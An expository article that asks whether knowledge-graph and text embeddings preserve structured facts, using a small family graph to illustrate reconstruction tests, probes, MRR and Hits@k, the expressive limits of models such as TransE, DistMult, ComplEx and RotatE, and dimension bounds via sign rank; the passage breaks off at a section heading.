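# Do vector representations preserve structured knowledge? Reconstruction tests, probes and their limits

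## What would it mean for vectors to keep the content of a knowledge graph?

A knowledge graph is a set of facts, each linking two entities, such as people, cities or events. Hogan, Blomqvist and colleagues (2020), in *Knowledge Graphs*, treat the entities as the nodes of a graph and the links as its edges. The term dates back to at least 1972 but became popular after Google announced its Knowledge Graph in 2012. Amazon, LinkedIn, Uber and many others followed. Companies use these graphs for purposes such as search, recommendations and risk assessment. Volunteers also maintain open graphs such as Wikidata.

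A knowledge graph is made up of triples, each with a subject, a relation type and an object. Eiter, Soldà and Xia (2026) give the example (Bob, lives, London) in *Post-Pruning vs. Early Stopping*. The relation type labels how the two entities are linked. The link points from the subject to the object (*A Review of Relational Machine Learning for Knowledge Graphs*, 2015). Real graphs can be very large. One benchmark in *What is Learned in Knowledge Graph Embeddings?* (2021), based on Wikidata, has 17,137,181 links of 535 types between 2,500,604 entities. Most real graphs are also incomplete, so a missing triple may be false or may be a fact that nobody has entered.

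A family with four facts is enough to show what can go wrong:

- (Ada, parent of, Ben)
- (Ben, parent of, Cleo)
- (Ada, married to, Dan)
- (Cleo, lives in, Oslo)

This graph has five entities and three relation types. It also implies facts that it doesn't list. Two parent links in a row make Ada Cleo's grandparent, and because marriage is symmetric, Dan is also married to Ada. The graph doesn't determine whether Dan is Ben's father.

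### From facts to vectors

An embedding is a vector (a list of numbers) that represents an entity, a relation, a text or an image. To embed a knowledge graph, a training procedure gives every entity and every relation type its own vector. It then adjusts the numbers until a score function, a formula that rates how plausible a triple is, gives true triples better scores than made-up ones. Niu (2024), in *Knowledge Graph Embeddings*, describes the aim as keeping the meaning and structure of the graph in a form fit for numerical computation. After training, the fact that Ada is a parent of Ben exists only in how the vectors for Ada, Ben and "parent of" combine, not in any single entry of Ada's vector.

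Other vectors come from text. A text embedding model turns a whole sentence or document into one vector. A language model computes a vector, called a hidden state, for each token (a word or piece of a word) at each of its layers. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, describe how hidden states arise in a transformer, the usual design of language models. Each token starts with an embedding, and every layer adds to it. Attention modules bring in information from other tokens, and small networks called multi-layer perceptrons transform the result at each position. In the sentence "Ada is the mother of Ben", the hidden state for "Ben" can therefore contain information about Ada. That hidden state would be different in another sentence, whereas an entity in a knowledge graph embedding usually has a single fixed vector.

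### Four damaged copies

If someone turns the family graph into vectors and then reconstructs a graph from them, the new graph could be wrong in at least four ways.

| Graph | Facts |
|---|---|
| Original | Ada parent of Ben; Ben parent of Cleo; Ada married to Dan; Cleo lives in Oslo |
| Rewired copy | Ada parent of Ben; Ben parent of Dan; Ada married to Cleo; Cleo lives in Oslo |
| Untyped copy | Ada → Ben; Ben → Cleo; Ada → Dan; Cleo → Oslo |
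| Undirected copy | parent link between Ada and Ben; parent link between Ben and Cleo; marriage between Ada and Dan; residence link between Cleo and Oslo |
| Merged copy | Ada parent of Ben/Dan; Ben/Dan parent of Cleo; Ada married to Ben/Dan; Cleo lives in Oslo |

The rewired copy links the wrong entities, but it still has two parent links, one marriage and one residence, and each entity has as many incoming and outgoing links as before. Someone could still use it for statistics about the family, but looking up a particular person can give wrong answers. For example, it now lists Cleo as Ada's spouse.

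The untyped copy connects the right entities but doesn't record how they are related. *Triple2Vec* (2019) notes that, in general, a link gets its meaning from its label, not from its endpoints alone. The copy can still be used to find related items or the shortest path from Ada to Oslo, but not to distinguish Ada's child from her husband. The rule for finding grandchildren also fails, because following two links from Ada correctly leads to Cleo, but following two links from Ben leads to Oslo, which is a city.

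Losing the directions harms some links more than others. Marriage is symmetric, so that link loses nothing, and anyone who knows that Oslo is a city can restore the direction of the residence link. But each of the two parent links could point either way. Ada may be Cleo's grandmother or her grandchild, Ben may be the parent of both women, or both women may be Ben's parents. The undirected copy fits all four families equally well, so it is useless for tracing ancestry or settling an inheritance. Losing the directions would damage a graph of causes and effects in the same way.

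The merged copy gets identity wrong, which Hogan and colleagues use to mean which nodes refer to the same real-world entity. It turns Ben and Dan into one person, who is both Ada's son and her husband. In a graph for risk assessment, this kind of mistake would put one customer's debts on another's record. With vectors, two entities can be partly merged, because their embeddings can be so close together that few readouts will separate them. For example, Niu describes how TransE, an early embedding model, pushes London and Liverpool towards the same vector because both are cities in Britain.

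A checker who asked only about the four original facts would find nothing wrong with the undirected copy or the merged copy. Ada is a parent of Ben in both, for example. The errors are extra facts (Ben is a parent of Ada, Ada is a parent of Dan), which the checker would find only by asking about false triples too.

### Present, decodable, used

Saying that a vector "preserved" information can mean that the vector carries the information, that the information is in a format some further process could readily use, or, most strongly, that the system actually uses it. In *Use and usability*, Baker, Lange and colleagues (2026) reviewed how neuroscientists, philosophers and computer scientists speak of representations and found all three claims.

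Merely storing a graph's facts in a vector is easy. Five entities and three relation types allow 5 × 3 × 5 = 75 possible triples, including nonsensical ones such as Oslo being its own parent. Any such graph is a list of 75 yes-or-no answers, so a single whole number with 75 binary digits, which is a one-dimensional vector, can hold the whole graph. A program that knows how the triples are numbered can read every fact from it without error, but a linear readout, which can only multiply the number by a constant and compare the result with a threshold, would recover the leading digit and little else.

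Encryption raises the same issue in real life. Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, note that an encrypted message and its plain text hold the same information for someone with unlimited computing power, and very different amounts for everyone else. They define usable information relative to a set $V$ of permitted predictors:

$$I_V(X \to Y) = H_V(Y) - H_V(Y \mid X)$$

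Here $H_V(Y)$ is the lowest average log loss that any predictor in $V$ can reach when predicting $Y$ without seeing $X$, and $H_V(Y \mid X)$ is the lowest it can reach after seeing $X$. If $V$ contains every possible function, the formula gives ordinary mutual information, which processing $X$ can never increase, but with a smaller $V$, processing can increase the formula's value. For example, decrypting a message adds no information in Shannon's sense but makes the message far more usable, and the layers of a neural network may do something similar to their input.

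A property is decodable if a stated kind of readout can recover it. Su and Zhang (2026), in *Encoding, Decodability, and Use*, treat decodability as depending jointly on the representation, the family of readouts and the error one is willing to accept. They give a small example in which information about a variable is present but the variable is not decodable. Let $M$ be a number drawn from a bell curve centred on zero, and let the representation store only $M^2$. This keeps the size of $M$ but loses its sign. No readout, however complex, can then estimate $M$ with a smaller squared error than the constant guess of zero. Similarly, the undirected copy keeps the link but loses its direction.

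To show that a model uses a property, Su and Zhang require an intervention that changes the property and tests whether the output changes. They give the example of a representation that stores two unrelated numbers, $M$ and $Z$, and a classifier whose output depends only on the sign of $Z$. Anyone can read $M$ exactly from the representation, but changing it does not affect the classifier's output. In *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference*, Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) cite a similar case in human vision, where experimenters could decode an object's category from broad parts of the visual system, but only some of those signals predicted how people sorted the objects.

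What counts as using a fact depends on the kind of vector. A knowledge graph embedding model makes predictions with a score function, so a fact that the function cannot extract from the vectors does not affect those predictions. In a language model, the later layers use the hidden states. Nobody designed how they do this, so researchers have to find out by experiment.

Every test measures a vector together with a readout, the procedure that turns the vector into an answer. A wrong answer may be the fault of either. A right answer doesn't prove that the vector holds the facts, because a readout that had memorised the four family facts would return them even from a blank vector.

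Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025), in *Inside-Out*, build this dependence into their definition of knowledge. They define a language model's knowledge of a triple as the share of right-wrong answer pairs in which a given scoring method ranks the right answer higher. They tested three models of 7 to 9 billion parameters on about 1,700 questions. Some scoring methods used only the probabilities that the models gave to words, and another used a linear classifier trained on the hidden states. For the same models and questions, measured knowledge was on average 40% higher with the classifier than with the probabilities, with a gap of 57% for Gemma and only 14% for Llama.

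### Three families of test

A reconstruction test rebuilds the source from its vectors and compares the copy with the original. For the family, a tester would run all 75 candidate triples through a readout, keep those that score above some threshold, and count the true facts that are missing and the false ones that were kept. Lowering the threshold recovers more true facts but also lets in more false ones, so the tester needs to justify the choice. Reconstruction is much harder for large graphs. The Wikidata benchmark with 2.5 million entities allows about 3.3 quadrillion candidate triples, of which 17 million are in the graph. A readout that wrongly accepted one candidate in a million would add about three billion false facts. For a text embedding, the source to rebuild is the text itself.

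The second approach is to train a probe, which Belinkov (2021) describes in *Probing Classifiers* as a classifier trained to predict some property from a model's representations. The researcher picks a property, such as which of two people is the parent, and collects hidden states for many examples where the answer is known. The model stays frozen while a small classifier learns to predict the answer from these vectors, and the researcher then tests the classifier on new examples. A linear probe computes a weighted sum of the vector's entries, while a more flexible probe adds one or more nonlinear layers. High accuracy shows that the probe can extract the property from the vector, but showing that the model also does so requires separate evidence.

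Questioning the model means asking it for the fact, as in "Who is Ben's mother?", without working on the vectors directly. The model itself reads out the fact, so a right answer that is not a lucky guess is evidence that the fact is present, decodable and used. A wrong answer is harder to interpret. Gekhman and colleagues point out that the answer can change with how the question is phrased or how the next word is picked, and that a model may produce a wrong answer while giving a right one a higher probability. The counterpart for knowledge graph embeddings is link prediction, in which the model ranks every entity as a candidate to fill the gap in a triple such as (Ben, parent of, ?).

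### Scoring the rankings: MRR and Hits@k

Two metrics summarize most link prediction results, both based on the rank of the correct answer, where 1 is best. Mean reciprocal rank (MRR) is the average of one divided by the rank. Hits@k is the share of queries whose correct answer ranks in the top $k$.

Take two triples from the family, (Ben, parent of, Cleo) and (Cleo, lives in, Oslo). Each gives two queries, one with the object missing and one with the subject missing. Suppose that a model ranks the right entity as follows:

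| Query | Right answer | Rank | 1 / rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| (Ben, parent of, ?) | Cleo | 1 | 1 |
| (?, parent of, Cleo) | Ben | 2 | 0.5 |
| (Cleo, lives in, ?) | Oslo | 1 | 1 |
| (?, lives in, Oslo) | Cleo | 4 | 0.25 |

MRR is (1 + 0.5 + 1 + 0.25) / 4, or about 0.69. Hits@1 is 2/4 = 0.5 and Hits@3 is 3/4 = 0.75. If Ben moved up from second place to first, MRR would rise to 0.81 and Hits@3 would stay the same. If Cleo slipped from fourth place to fifth in the last query, MRR would fall by just over 0.01. Eiter and colleagues therefore recommend Hits@k when a user can take in a short list at once, and MRR when checking each answer takes effort. They also describe the usual "filtered" procedure, which removes other correct answers before ranking, so a second child of Ada in the graph would not push Ben down the list.

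An MRR of 0.69 is less impressive than it sounds when there are only five candidates, because a random ranking would average 0.46. With 2.5 million candidates, a random ranking would average almost 0. For this reason, Hoyt, Berrendorf and colleagues (2022), in *A Unified Framework for Rank-based Evaluation Metrics for Link Prediction*, warn against comparing raw scores across graphs of different sizes. One remedy they propose is to subtract the score expected by chance and rescale, so that chance gives 0 and a perfect ranking gives 1. This lowers the family's 0.69 to 0.42. In their experiments, an embedding model called TuckER had a higher raw MRR on a graph of 14 entities than on one of about 40,000, but the adjustment reversed that order.

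Ties can also inflate a model's MRR. Under the formula that Eiter and colleagues give, only candidates that score strictly higher worsen the right answer's rank. If Ben and Dan had identical vectors, as in the merged copy, Dan would tie with Ben on (Ada, parent of, ?) and Ben would keep first place. A model that gave all five entities the same vector would get a perfect MRR of 1. Counting each tie as half a place lost prevents this. Even then, the queries all come from true triples and always have a right answer, so a model can rank well on every query and still give a high score to a false triple in which Oslo has a child.

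## Which relations and directions can a vector model represent at all?

We can show certain limits of embedding models algebraically, before training them. Some models give a triple and its reverse the same score, so they would turn the family graph into its undirected copy whatever vectors they learned. Others keep directions but cannot easily represent marriages, or children who have two parents.

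### Four score functions and one family

*RotatE* (Sun, Deng and colleagues, 2019) compares all four score functions below. The vectors $s$, $r$ and $o$ represent the subject, the relation type and the object, and a higher score means a more plausible triple.

| Model | Score of a triple | What the relation does |
|---|---|---|
| TransE (2013) | $-\lVert s + r - o \rVert$ | Moves the subject by a fixed step |
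| DistMult (2014) | $\sum_i s_i r_i o_i$ | Weights each entry of a product |
| ComplEx (2016) | $\mathrm{Re} \sum_i s_i r_i \bar{o}_i$ | The same, with complex numbers |
| RotatE (2019) | $-\lVert s \circ r - o \rVert$, with every $r_i$ of length 1 | Rotates each entry of the subject |

In this TransE example, Ada is at (0, 0) and "parent of" is the step (1, 0). Her child Ben is then at (1, 0), and his child Cleo is at (2, 0). If "lives in" is the step (0, 1), Cleo's home, Oslo, is at (2, 1). All three facts get the best possible score, 0. The false triple (Ben, parent of, Ada) gets −2, because a parent step from Ben leads to (2, 0), two units from Ada. Two parent steps lead from a grandparent to a grandchild, and the step (−1, 0) means "child of".

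Marriage is harder. Write $a$ for Ada, $d$ for Dan and $m$ for the marriage step. The errors in the two directions add up to

$$(a + m - d) + (d + m - a) = 2m$$

so their lengths add up to at least twice the length of $m$. Training that reduces both errors pushes $m$ towards zero, and both errors can vanish only if $m = 0$ and Dan has the same vector as Ada. Dan then gets a perfect score as Ben's father, which the graph left open. With a zero step, everyone is also a perfect match as their own spouse. TransE could avoid this by fitting only the direction that the graph lists, but it would then reject (Dan, married to, Ada).

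**DistMult** gives a triple and its reverse the same score. Let Ada be (1, 2), Ben (3, 1) and "parent of" (2, −1). The true triple, "Ada is a parent of Ben", scores 1·2·3 + 2·(−1)·1 = 4, and the reverse scores 3·2·1 + 1·(−1)·2 = 4. Changing the numbers or adding dimensions doesn't help, because $s_i r_i o_i = o_i r_i s_i$ for every entry, so any threshold accepts both directions or neither.

This also affects rankings. The query (Ben, parent of, ?) should rank Cleo above Ada, and (?, parent of, Ben) should rank Ada above Cleo. DistMult compares the same two scores for both queries, so it gets at least one wrong. *On the Theoretical Limitations of Embedding-based Link Prediction* (Badreddine, van Krieken and Serafini, 2026) describes the common workaround of adding an inverse of each relation type, here "child of", with its own vector. The second query becomes (Ben, child of, ?), and DistMult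 can then rank the answers to both queries correctly. It still gives (Ben, parent of, Ada) the same score as the true triple (Ada, parent of, Ben), so a model can rank answers well without representing the direction of the relation.

**ComplEx.** A complex number has a real part and an imaginary part, and its conjugate (the bar in the formula) flips the sign of the imaginary part. ComplEx takes the conjugate of the object only, so swapping subject and object can change the score. One complex number per entity can represent the parent links. Let Ada be 1, Ben $i$, Cleo −1 and "parent of" $i$. Then (Ada, parent of, Ben) scores $1 \cdot i \cdot (-i) = 1$ and its reverse scores $i \cdot i \cdot 1 = -1$. (Ben, parent of, Cleo) and its reverse also score 1 and −1, while (Ada, parent of, Cleo) scores 0, the real part of $-i$. A relation represented by a real number, such as 1 for "married to", gets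 the same score in both directions.

Trouillon, Dance and colleagues (2017) prove in *Knowledge Graph Completion via Complex Tensor Factorization* that this form can express any single relation. Let $X$ be the square table of desired scores for all pairs of entities, and let $Z = X + iX^\top$. $Z$ commutes with its conjugate transpose, which is $-iZ$. By a standard theorem, $Z$ then factors into one complex vector per entity and one for the relation, and the real part of $Z$ is $X$. The proof may use as many complex dimensions as there are entities.

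**RotatE.** Multiplying by $i$ is a quarter turn in the complex plane, and multiplying by −1 is a half turn. Two complex numbers per vector are enough for the whole family:

| Entity | Vector | Relation type | Vector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ada | (1, 1) | parent of | ($i$, 1) |
| Ben | ($i$, 1) | married to | (1, −1) |
| Cleo | (−1, 1) | lives in | (1, $i$) |
| Dan | (1, −1) | | |
| Oslo | (−1, $i$) | | |

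Of the 75 candidate triples, only the four facts and the reverse of the marriage score 0. Every other candidate misses by at least 1.4. Marriage is represented as a half turn, and two half turns lead back to the start, so the relation holds in both directions even though Ada and Dan have different vectors.

Sun and colleagues list four patterns that a model should handle: symmetric relations, antisymmetric relations (which never hold in both directions), inverses, and compositions such as parent of a parent. Of the six models they compare, they find that only RotatE handles all four. TransE handles all but symmetry, ComplEx handles all but composition, and DistMult handles only symmetry.

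Even so, RotatE cannot represent an ordinary family exactly. A rotation takes each subject to one point, so if Ada had a second child, the two children would need the same vector. Only one point rotates to any given object, so if Dan were Ben's father, he would need the same vector as Ada. Rotations in the complex plane also give the same result in either order. Suppose Dan has a child from an earlier marriage and Ben has a wife. Marriage followed by parenthood leads from Ada to Dan's child, and parenthood followed by marriage leads to Ben's wife, so RotatE would give these two people the same vector. TransE has the same three problems.

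One fix is to use only part of each entity's vector for a given relation. Niu describes TransH, which projects entities onto a separate plane for each relation type before applying the TransE step. Suppose "parent of" drops the second entry and adds 1 to the first. Ada can then be (0, 0), Dan (0, 1), Ben (1, 0) and his sister (1, 1). Both parents match both children exactly, and all four people have different vectors. DistMult and ComplEx don't need this fix because any number of objects can score above a threshold.

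### Why one form doesn't suit every relation

In *Interpreting Knowledge Graph Relation Representation from Word Embeddings*, Allen, Balažević and Hospedales (2019) ask which operation a model needs to represent each kind of relation. They start from word embeddings, whose vectors reflect which other words a word tends to appear with. "Milk" and "cheese", for example, both appear near words about dairy and breakfast. To test for such relatedness, a model has to compare the part the two vectors share and ignore the rest, which requires multiplying by a matrix. "King" appears with most of the same words as "man", and also with words about royalty. They call this relation a specialisation, and a model can capture the difference by adding a vector. In a context shift, the object may lose some of the subject's associations and gain others. Specialisations and context shifts also involve some relatedness,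 so they need both multiplication and addition.

The theory predicts that relatedness relations have short step vectors and nearly symmetric matrices. Allen and colleagues checked this on WN18RR, a benchmark built from the WordNet database of English word meanings. In TuckER, which has a full matrix for each relation type, the matrices for relatedness relations scored 0.50 to 0.54 on a symmetry scale from −1 to 1, and the others scored 0.04 to 0.13. In an additive model with an extra bias term for each entity, step vectors were shorter than 1 for relatedness relations and longer than 1.5 for the rest, as predicted. In TransE itself, the lengths for the two groups overlapped.

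MuRE, which combines addition and multiplication, ranked best overall on this benchmark, with Hits@10 of 0.57, compared with 0.51 for DistMult and 0.38 for TransE. But the additive model with biases reached 0.52, so the lack of multiplication explains only a small part of TransE's low score.

### Storage is not the bottleneck

A graph with 1,000 entities and 10 relation types has 1,000 × 10 × 1,000 = 10 million possible triples. Suppose that 5,000 of them are facts. The number of bits needed to say which 5,000 is

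$$\log_2 \binom{10{,}000{,}000}{5{,}000} \approx 62{,}000$$

or about 12 bits per fact. If each entity has a vector of 100 numbers and each number takes 32 bits, the entity vectors hold 3.2 million bits, about fifty times as much as the graph needs.

The hard part is reading the facts back out, as it was with the family graph packed into a single number. An embedding model must use the same simple formula to read every fact, and few arrangements of numbers make that formula give the right answer to all 10 million questions.

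Badreddine and colleagues study the most common formula, a dot product between a query vector and an object vector. A model can compute the query vector from the subject and the relation type by any method, from DistMult's multiplication to a large neural network. The formula covers DistMult, ComplEx, TuckER and most neural models for knowledge graphs.

The smallest case that shows a limit has one dimension and three entities. Suppose Ben is represented by the number −2, Cleo by −0.5 and Dan by 3. A query is also a single number, and multiplying it by each entity's number gives that entity's score. A positive query ranks Dan first, then Cleo, then Ben, and a negative query reverses the order. Only two of the six possible rankings can occur, and Cleo never comes first, so the model can't correctly answer a question whose only answer is Cleo. A bigger network for computing the query wouldn't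 help, since it would still output one number.

With two dimensions, the three entities can be placed at the corners of a triangle around the origin, and all six rankings become possible. If positive scores mean true and negative scores mean false, the three entities have eight possible patterns of true and false. One dimension allows two of these patterns, two dimensions allow six, and three dimensions allow all eight.

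### Rankings, signs and distributions

How many dimensions a graph needs depends on what the scores have to get right. Badreddine and colleagues distinguish three goals:

- **Rankings:** for every query, each true object scores higher than each false one.
- **Signs:** every true triple scores above zero and every false one below.
- **Distributions:** for every query, all true objects share one high score and all false ones share one low score, so the scores can serve as probabilities.

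The graph can be reconstructed without error from scores with the correct signs, but not from correct rankings alone, because a ranking has no cutoff between true and false answers.

For a graph with $n$ entities, the minimum dimensions are:

| | Rankings | Signs | Distributions |
|---|---|---|---|
| To allow for every possible graph | $n-1$ | $n$ | $n-1$ |
| To fit one given graph | sign rank − 1 | sign rank | rank − 1 |

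The requirement in the first row cannot be met in practice for a graph with millions of entities. The second row matters more because nobody needs vectors that could fit every conceivable graph. The graph can be written as a matrix with a row for each pair of subject and relation type, a column for each object, and a plus or minus in each cell. A model with $d$ dimensions produces a matrix of scores whose rank is at most $d$, so every row is a weighted sum of the same $d$ rows. The sign rank is the lowest rank of any real matrix with the same signs as the graph's matrix, so a model with fewer dimensions than the sign rank must get some sign wrong. Rankings can require one dimension fewer because each query may have its own threshold.

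The sign rank can be far below the ordinary rank. Take 1,000 countries, each with its own capital. As a table of ones and zeros, this relation has rank 1,000, so exact distributions need at least 999 dimensions. For the signs, three are enough. Number the countries and their capitals from 1 to 1,000, give country $i$ the query vector $(\tfrac14 - i^2,\; 2i,\; -1)$ and give capital $t$ the vector $(1,\; t,\; t^2)$. The dot product is

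$$\tfrac14 - (t - i)^2$$

which is positive for the country's own capital and negative for all others.

This trick needs precise arithmetic, because the vectors contain values up to a million while the score for the right capital is only 0.25. With 10,000 countries, the squares reach 100 million. At that size, neighbouring numbers in the usual 32-bit format are 8 apart, so rounding erases the 0.25.

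Models that measure distance, such as TransE and RotatE, fall outside these theorems, but they don't gain much. For a query vector $q$ and an object vector $o$,

$$-\lVert q - o \rVert^2 = 2\,q \cdot o - \lVert q \rVert^2 - \lVert o \rVert^2$$

and the right-hand side is a dot product of two vectors with two extra entries each. If TransE uses ordinary straight-line distance in $d$ dimensions, it can therefore draw no distinction that a dot product in $d + 2$ dimensions could not.

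### How many dimensions would real graphs need?

Computing the sign rank of a large graph is impractical because the problem is NP-hard, but a 1985 construction by Alon and colleagues gives an upper limit. It places all objects along a line and gives each query a polynomial that is positive at its true objects and negative at the others. A query with $c$ true objects needs at most $2c$ zero crossings, one before and one after each object, so a polynomial of degree $2c$ is enough. Its $2c + 1$ coefficients are the entries of the query vector. So if no query has more than $c$ answers, $2c + 1$ dimensions are enough. In the capitals example, $c = 1$, so three dimensions are enough.

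The limit drops when the true objects are next to each other in the ordering, because one pair of crossings can enclose a whole block. Badreddine and colleagues used a fast sorting method to find a good order for four benchmark graphs. FB15k-237 holds general facts, and the other three are biomedical.

| Graph | Entities | Most objects for one query | Sufficient dimension, any order | Sufficient dimension, sorted |
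|---|---|---|---|---|
| FB15k-237 | 14,541 | 4,364 | 8,729 | 1,185 |
| Hetionet | 45,158 | 15,036 | 30,073 | 7,105 |
| ogbl-biokg | 93,773 | 29,328 | 58,657 | 6,051 |
| openbiolink | 180,992 | 18,420 | 36,841 | 8,471 |

A few extreme queries produce these large numbers. The average query in FB15k-237 has fewer than four answers.

Badreddine and colleagues trained models with 200 and 1,000 dimensions, well below most of these figures. Such models don't necessarily fail, because the figures are sufficient but not necessary, and the true sign rank could be much lower. However, the construction can assign any vector to each query, whereas ComplEx must build its query vectors from the same entity vectors that serve as objects. The best known sufficient dimension for ComplEx can be as large as the sign rank multiplied by twice the number of relation types. No dimension is sufficient for DistMult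 if the graph contains a one-way relation such as "parent of".

If the dot product is the bottleneck, a different last step should help. Badreddine and colleagues tried a mixture of softmaxes, which are functions that turn a list of scores into probabilities that add up to 1. Their layer computes four query vectors from the original one, scores each against the same object vectors, applies a softmax to each list of scores, and averages the four sets of probabilities with learned weights. On FB15k-237, with 200 dimensions, this raised the rank of the table of log probabilities from at most 201 to 14,501, almost the maximum, with only 10% more parameters.

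At 1,000 dimensions, average MRR rose by 0.035 on Hetionet, 0.024 on ogbl-biokg and 0.021 on openbiolink, but by only 0.002 on FB15k-237, the smallest of the four graphs. The theory predicts this pattern, but two details complicate it. The gains were smaller at 200 dimensions, where a shortage of rank should hurt most. Also, DistMult's MRR on ogbl-biokg rose from 0.801 to 0.821 with the extra network layers alone and to 0.837 when four softmaxes were mixed, so more than half of the total gain did not come from breaking the bottleneck.

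### An earlier dispute about triangles

A similar argument took place over graphs with a single kind of link, such as social networks. These graphs tend to be sparse but full of triangles, since two friends of the same person are often friends too. In *The impossibility of low rank representations for triangle-rich complex networks*, Seshadhri, Stolman and colleagues (2020) considered models that give each node one vector and set the chance of a link between two nodes to the dot product of their vectors, cut off at 0 and 1. They proved that if such a model produces many triangles among nodes with few links, its dimension must grow almost in proportion to the number of nodes. They also fitted 100-dimensional embeddings to real networks. In a network of physics co-authors, the embeddings roughly kept the total number of triangles, but among authors with few links they produced 100 to 1,000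 times fewer triangles than the real network has.

To represent 1,000 separate triangles, the model needs at least 500 dimensions. If we pick one node from each triangle, no two of these nodes share a link, so no two of their vectors may have a positive dot product. In $d$ dimensions, at most $2d$ non-zero vectors can satisfy this (for example, one vector in each direction along each axis).

Chanpuriya, Tsourakakis and colleagues (2020), in *Node Embeddings and Exact Low-Rank Representations of Complex Networks*, replied that the limit comes from using a single vector per node. They gave each node two vectors, one for each end of a link, so that three dimensions are enough for any number of separate triangles. Each triangle's nodes are placed close together on a line, with different triangles more than 2 units apart, and each pair's score is 2 minus the squared distance between them. This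 is the formula used for the capitals, with small clusters in place of single points. They also used the polynomial construction to show that $2c + 1$ dimensions are enough for any graph in which no node has more than $c$ links.

Their method also found exact embeddings of 11 real networks with roughly 2,700 to 19,600 nodes, at dimensions between 16 and 128. A Facebook network of 4,039 people needed 32 dimensions, whereas random graphs with similar numbers of links per node needed 96, so the method was using some regularity in the real network beyond the number of links per node. Seshadhri and colleagues' theorem still holds for the models it covers, but knowledge graph models that compute a separate query vector are closer to the two-vector case.

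### Search results and family trees

Search engines that use text embeddings rely on the same dot product. They return the documents whose vectors best match the vector of the query. Weller, Boratko and colleagues (2025), in *On the Theoretical Limitations of Embedding-Based Retrieval*, ask how many dimensions it takes for every possible set of $k$ documents out of $n$ to be the top result of some query. They require a clear gap of $2\gamma$ between the scores of the right and wrong documents, with all vectors of length 1, and prove that

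$$d \ge \frac{\log \binom{n}{k}}{\log(1 + 1/\gamma)}$$

Queries for different sets of documents must point in clearly different directions, and a space with few dimensions can hold only a limited number of such directions. With a gap of 0.2 and a million documents, covering all pairs takes at least 12 dimensions and covering all sets of 100 at least 425.

The gap makes a large difference. Without it, the polynomial construction can retrieve every pair from any number of documents in five dimensions, given unlimited precision. Weller and colleagues also adjusted the vectors directly by gradient descent, without using text or a language model. To retrieve every pair among 100 documents, their optimiser needed more than 18 dimensions, while the bound is 4.

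Hierarchies are easier, because their sets of answers have a regular structure. Gokhale, Indyk and colleagues (2026), in *Compact Geometric Representations of Hierarchies*, prove that three dimensions can represent who descends from whom in any tree, however large or deep. Walk through the tree from the root, visiting each branch in full before moving on, and note when you enter and leave each node. For the family, you enter Ada at time 1, Ben at 2 and Cleo at 3, and leave Cleo at 4, Ben at 5 and Ada at 6. If $e$ is the time of entry and $f$ the time of leaving, then the score for "$u$ is an ancestor of $v$" is

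$$(f_u - e_v)(e_v - e_u)$$

For Ada as an ancestor of Cleo, the formula gives (6 − 3)(3 − 1) = 6, which is positive. For Ben as an ancestor of Ada, it gives (5 − 1)(1 − 2) = −4. Multiplying out the formula gives a dot product of two vectors with three entries each. The formula works because the walk puts all of a person's descendants next to each other, so a single pair of crossings encloses them, however many there are.

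People have two parents, so real ancestry isn't a tree. If Dan is Ben's father, his link to Ben doesn't fit into the tree that starts with Ada. Gokhale and colleagues show that one extra dimension for each such link is enough, so this family needs at most four dimensions. For arbitrary graphs without loops, though, they prove that the number of dimensions may have to grow in proportion to the number of nodes.

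### Does training find the vectors that exist?

The sufficient dimensions above all show that suitable vectors exist, but training can fail to find them because it starts from random vectors and improves them in small steps.

*Hierarchical Retrieval* (You, Jayaram and colleagues, 2025) trained three-dimensional embeddings to find all the ancestors of a node in a small artificial hierarchy. Gokhale and colleagues' formula would solve this task perfectly. After standard training, the embeddings found 66% of the right answers. They almost always matched a node with itself but often missed its ancestors. Further training on ancestors only, stopped before accuracy on the other matches dropped, raised the result to 97%. The dimension and the dot product stayed the same, so most of the original failure came from the training.

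They saw the same problem on 82,115 noun meanings from WordNet, where the ancestors of "cat" include "feline" and "carnivore". With 64 dimensions, the share of correct ancestors found was:

| Steps up from the word | 0 | 1 | 2 | 4 | 6 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard training | 100% | 94% | 87% | 60% | 36% | 19% |
| With the second stage | 100% | 91% | 92% | 93% | 91% | 76% |

Simply mixing more distant ancestors into the training data from the start worked badly: the model then almost never matched a word with itself.

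Training can also do better than a proof suggests. A construction by You and colleagues is guaranteed to succeed, but on artificial trees the trained embeddings needed far fewer dimensions. Chanpuriya and colleagues' optimiser likewise found exact embeddings well below the dimension that their theorem guarantees. Training may still fail on a graph that provably fits, so a failed run doesn't show that a graph cannot fit.

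Vectors can fit a graph exactly without capturing anything beyond the listed links. The polynomial construction works just as well when the capitals are numbered at random, and the resulting vectors don't help predict a capital that is missing from the graph. Chanpuriya and colleagues warn that an exact embedding may have overfitted the network, and in their first experiments such embeddings performed poorly at classifying nodes.

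## What comes back when a graph is rebuilt from its embeddings?

Vectors can often reproduce a graph exactly, but people usually make embeddings for other purposes, such as sorting nodes into groups. In *DeepWalking Backwards*, Chanpuriya, Musco and colleagues (2021) tested how much of a graph these embeddings preserve. They embedded six real networks, including the citation networks Cora and Citeseer, rebuilt a graph from each embedding and compared it with the original.

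### From random walks to vectors

The embeddings came from a variant of DeepWalk, a method adapted from language processing. DeepWalk takes random walks through a graph, treats each walk as a sentence, and gives similar vectors to nodes that often occur close together. The variant skips the sampling and calculates how often each pair of nodes would occur together in the long run.

Suppose the graph has $m$ links and node $v$ has $d_v$ of them. A walker moves from each node to a randomly chosen neighbour. Let $P^r_{uv}$ be the chance that a walker who starts at $u$ is at $v$ after $r$ steps. The table entry for the pair, with walks of up to $T$ steps, is

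$$M_{uv} = \log \max\left(1,\; \frac{2m}{T\,d_v} \sum_{r=1}^{T} P^r_{uv}\right)$$

The fraction compares how often the two nodes occur together with how often they would by chance. A value of 2 means they occur together twice as often as they would by chance. The logarithm is negative for pairs that occur together less often than chance, and the maximum sets those values to zero.

Without its relation types and directions, the family graph is a chain: Dan, Ada, Ben, Cleo, Oslo. With $T = 2$, Dan and Ada occur together twice as often as chance predicts, so their entry is log 2, or 0.69. Ada and Ben, who share a link, and Dan and Ben, who don't, both occur together exactly as often as chance predicts, so both pairs get an entry of 0. Since a single entry isn't enough to tell whether two nodes share a link, rebuilding the graph requires the whole table.

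The last step compresses the table by using an eigendecomposition to write it as a sum of simple patterns and keeping only the $k$ strongest. Each node's vector has one entry for each of these patterns, which records how strongly the node contributes to it. Chanpuriya and colleagues tried values of $k$ from 16 to 2,048.

### Two ways back

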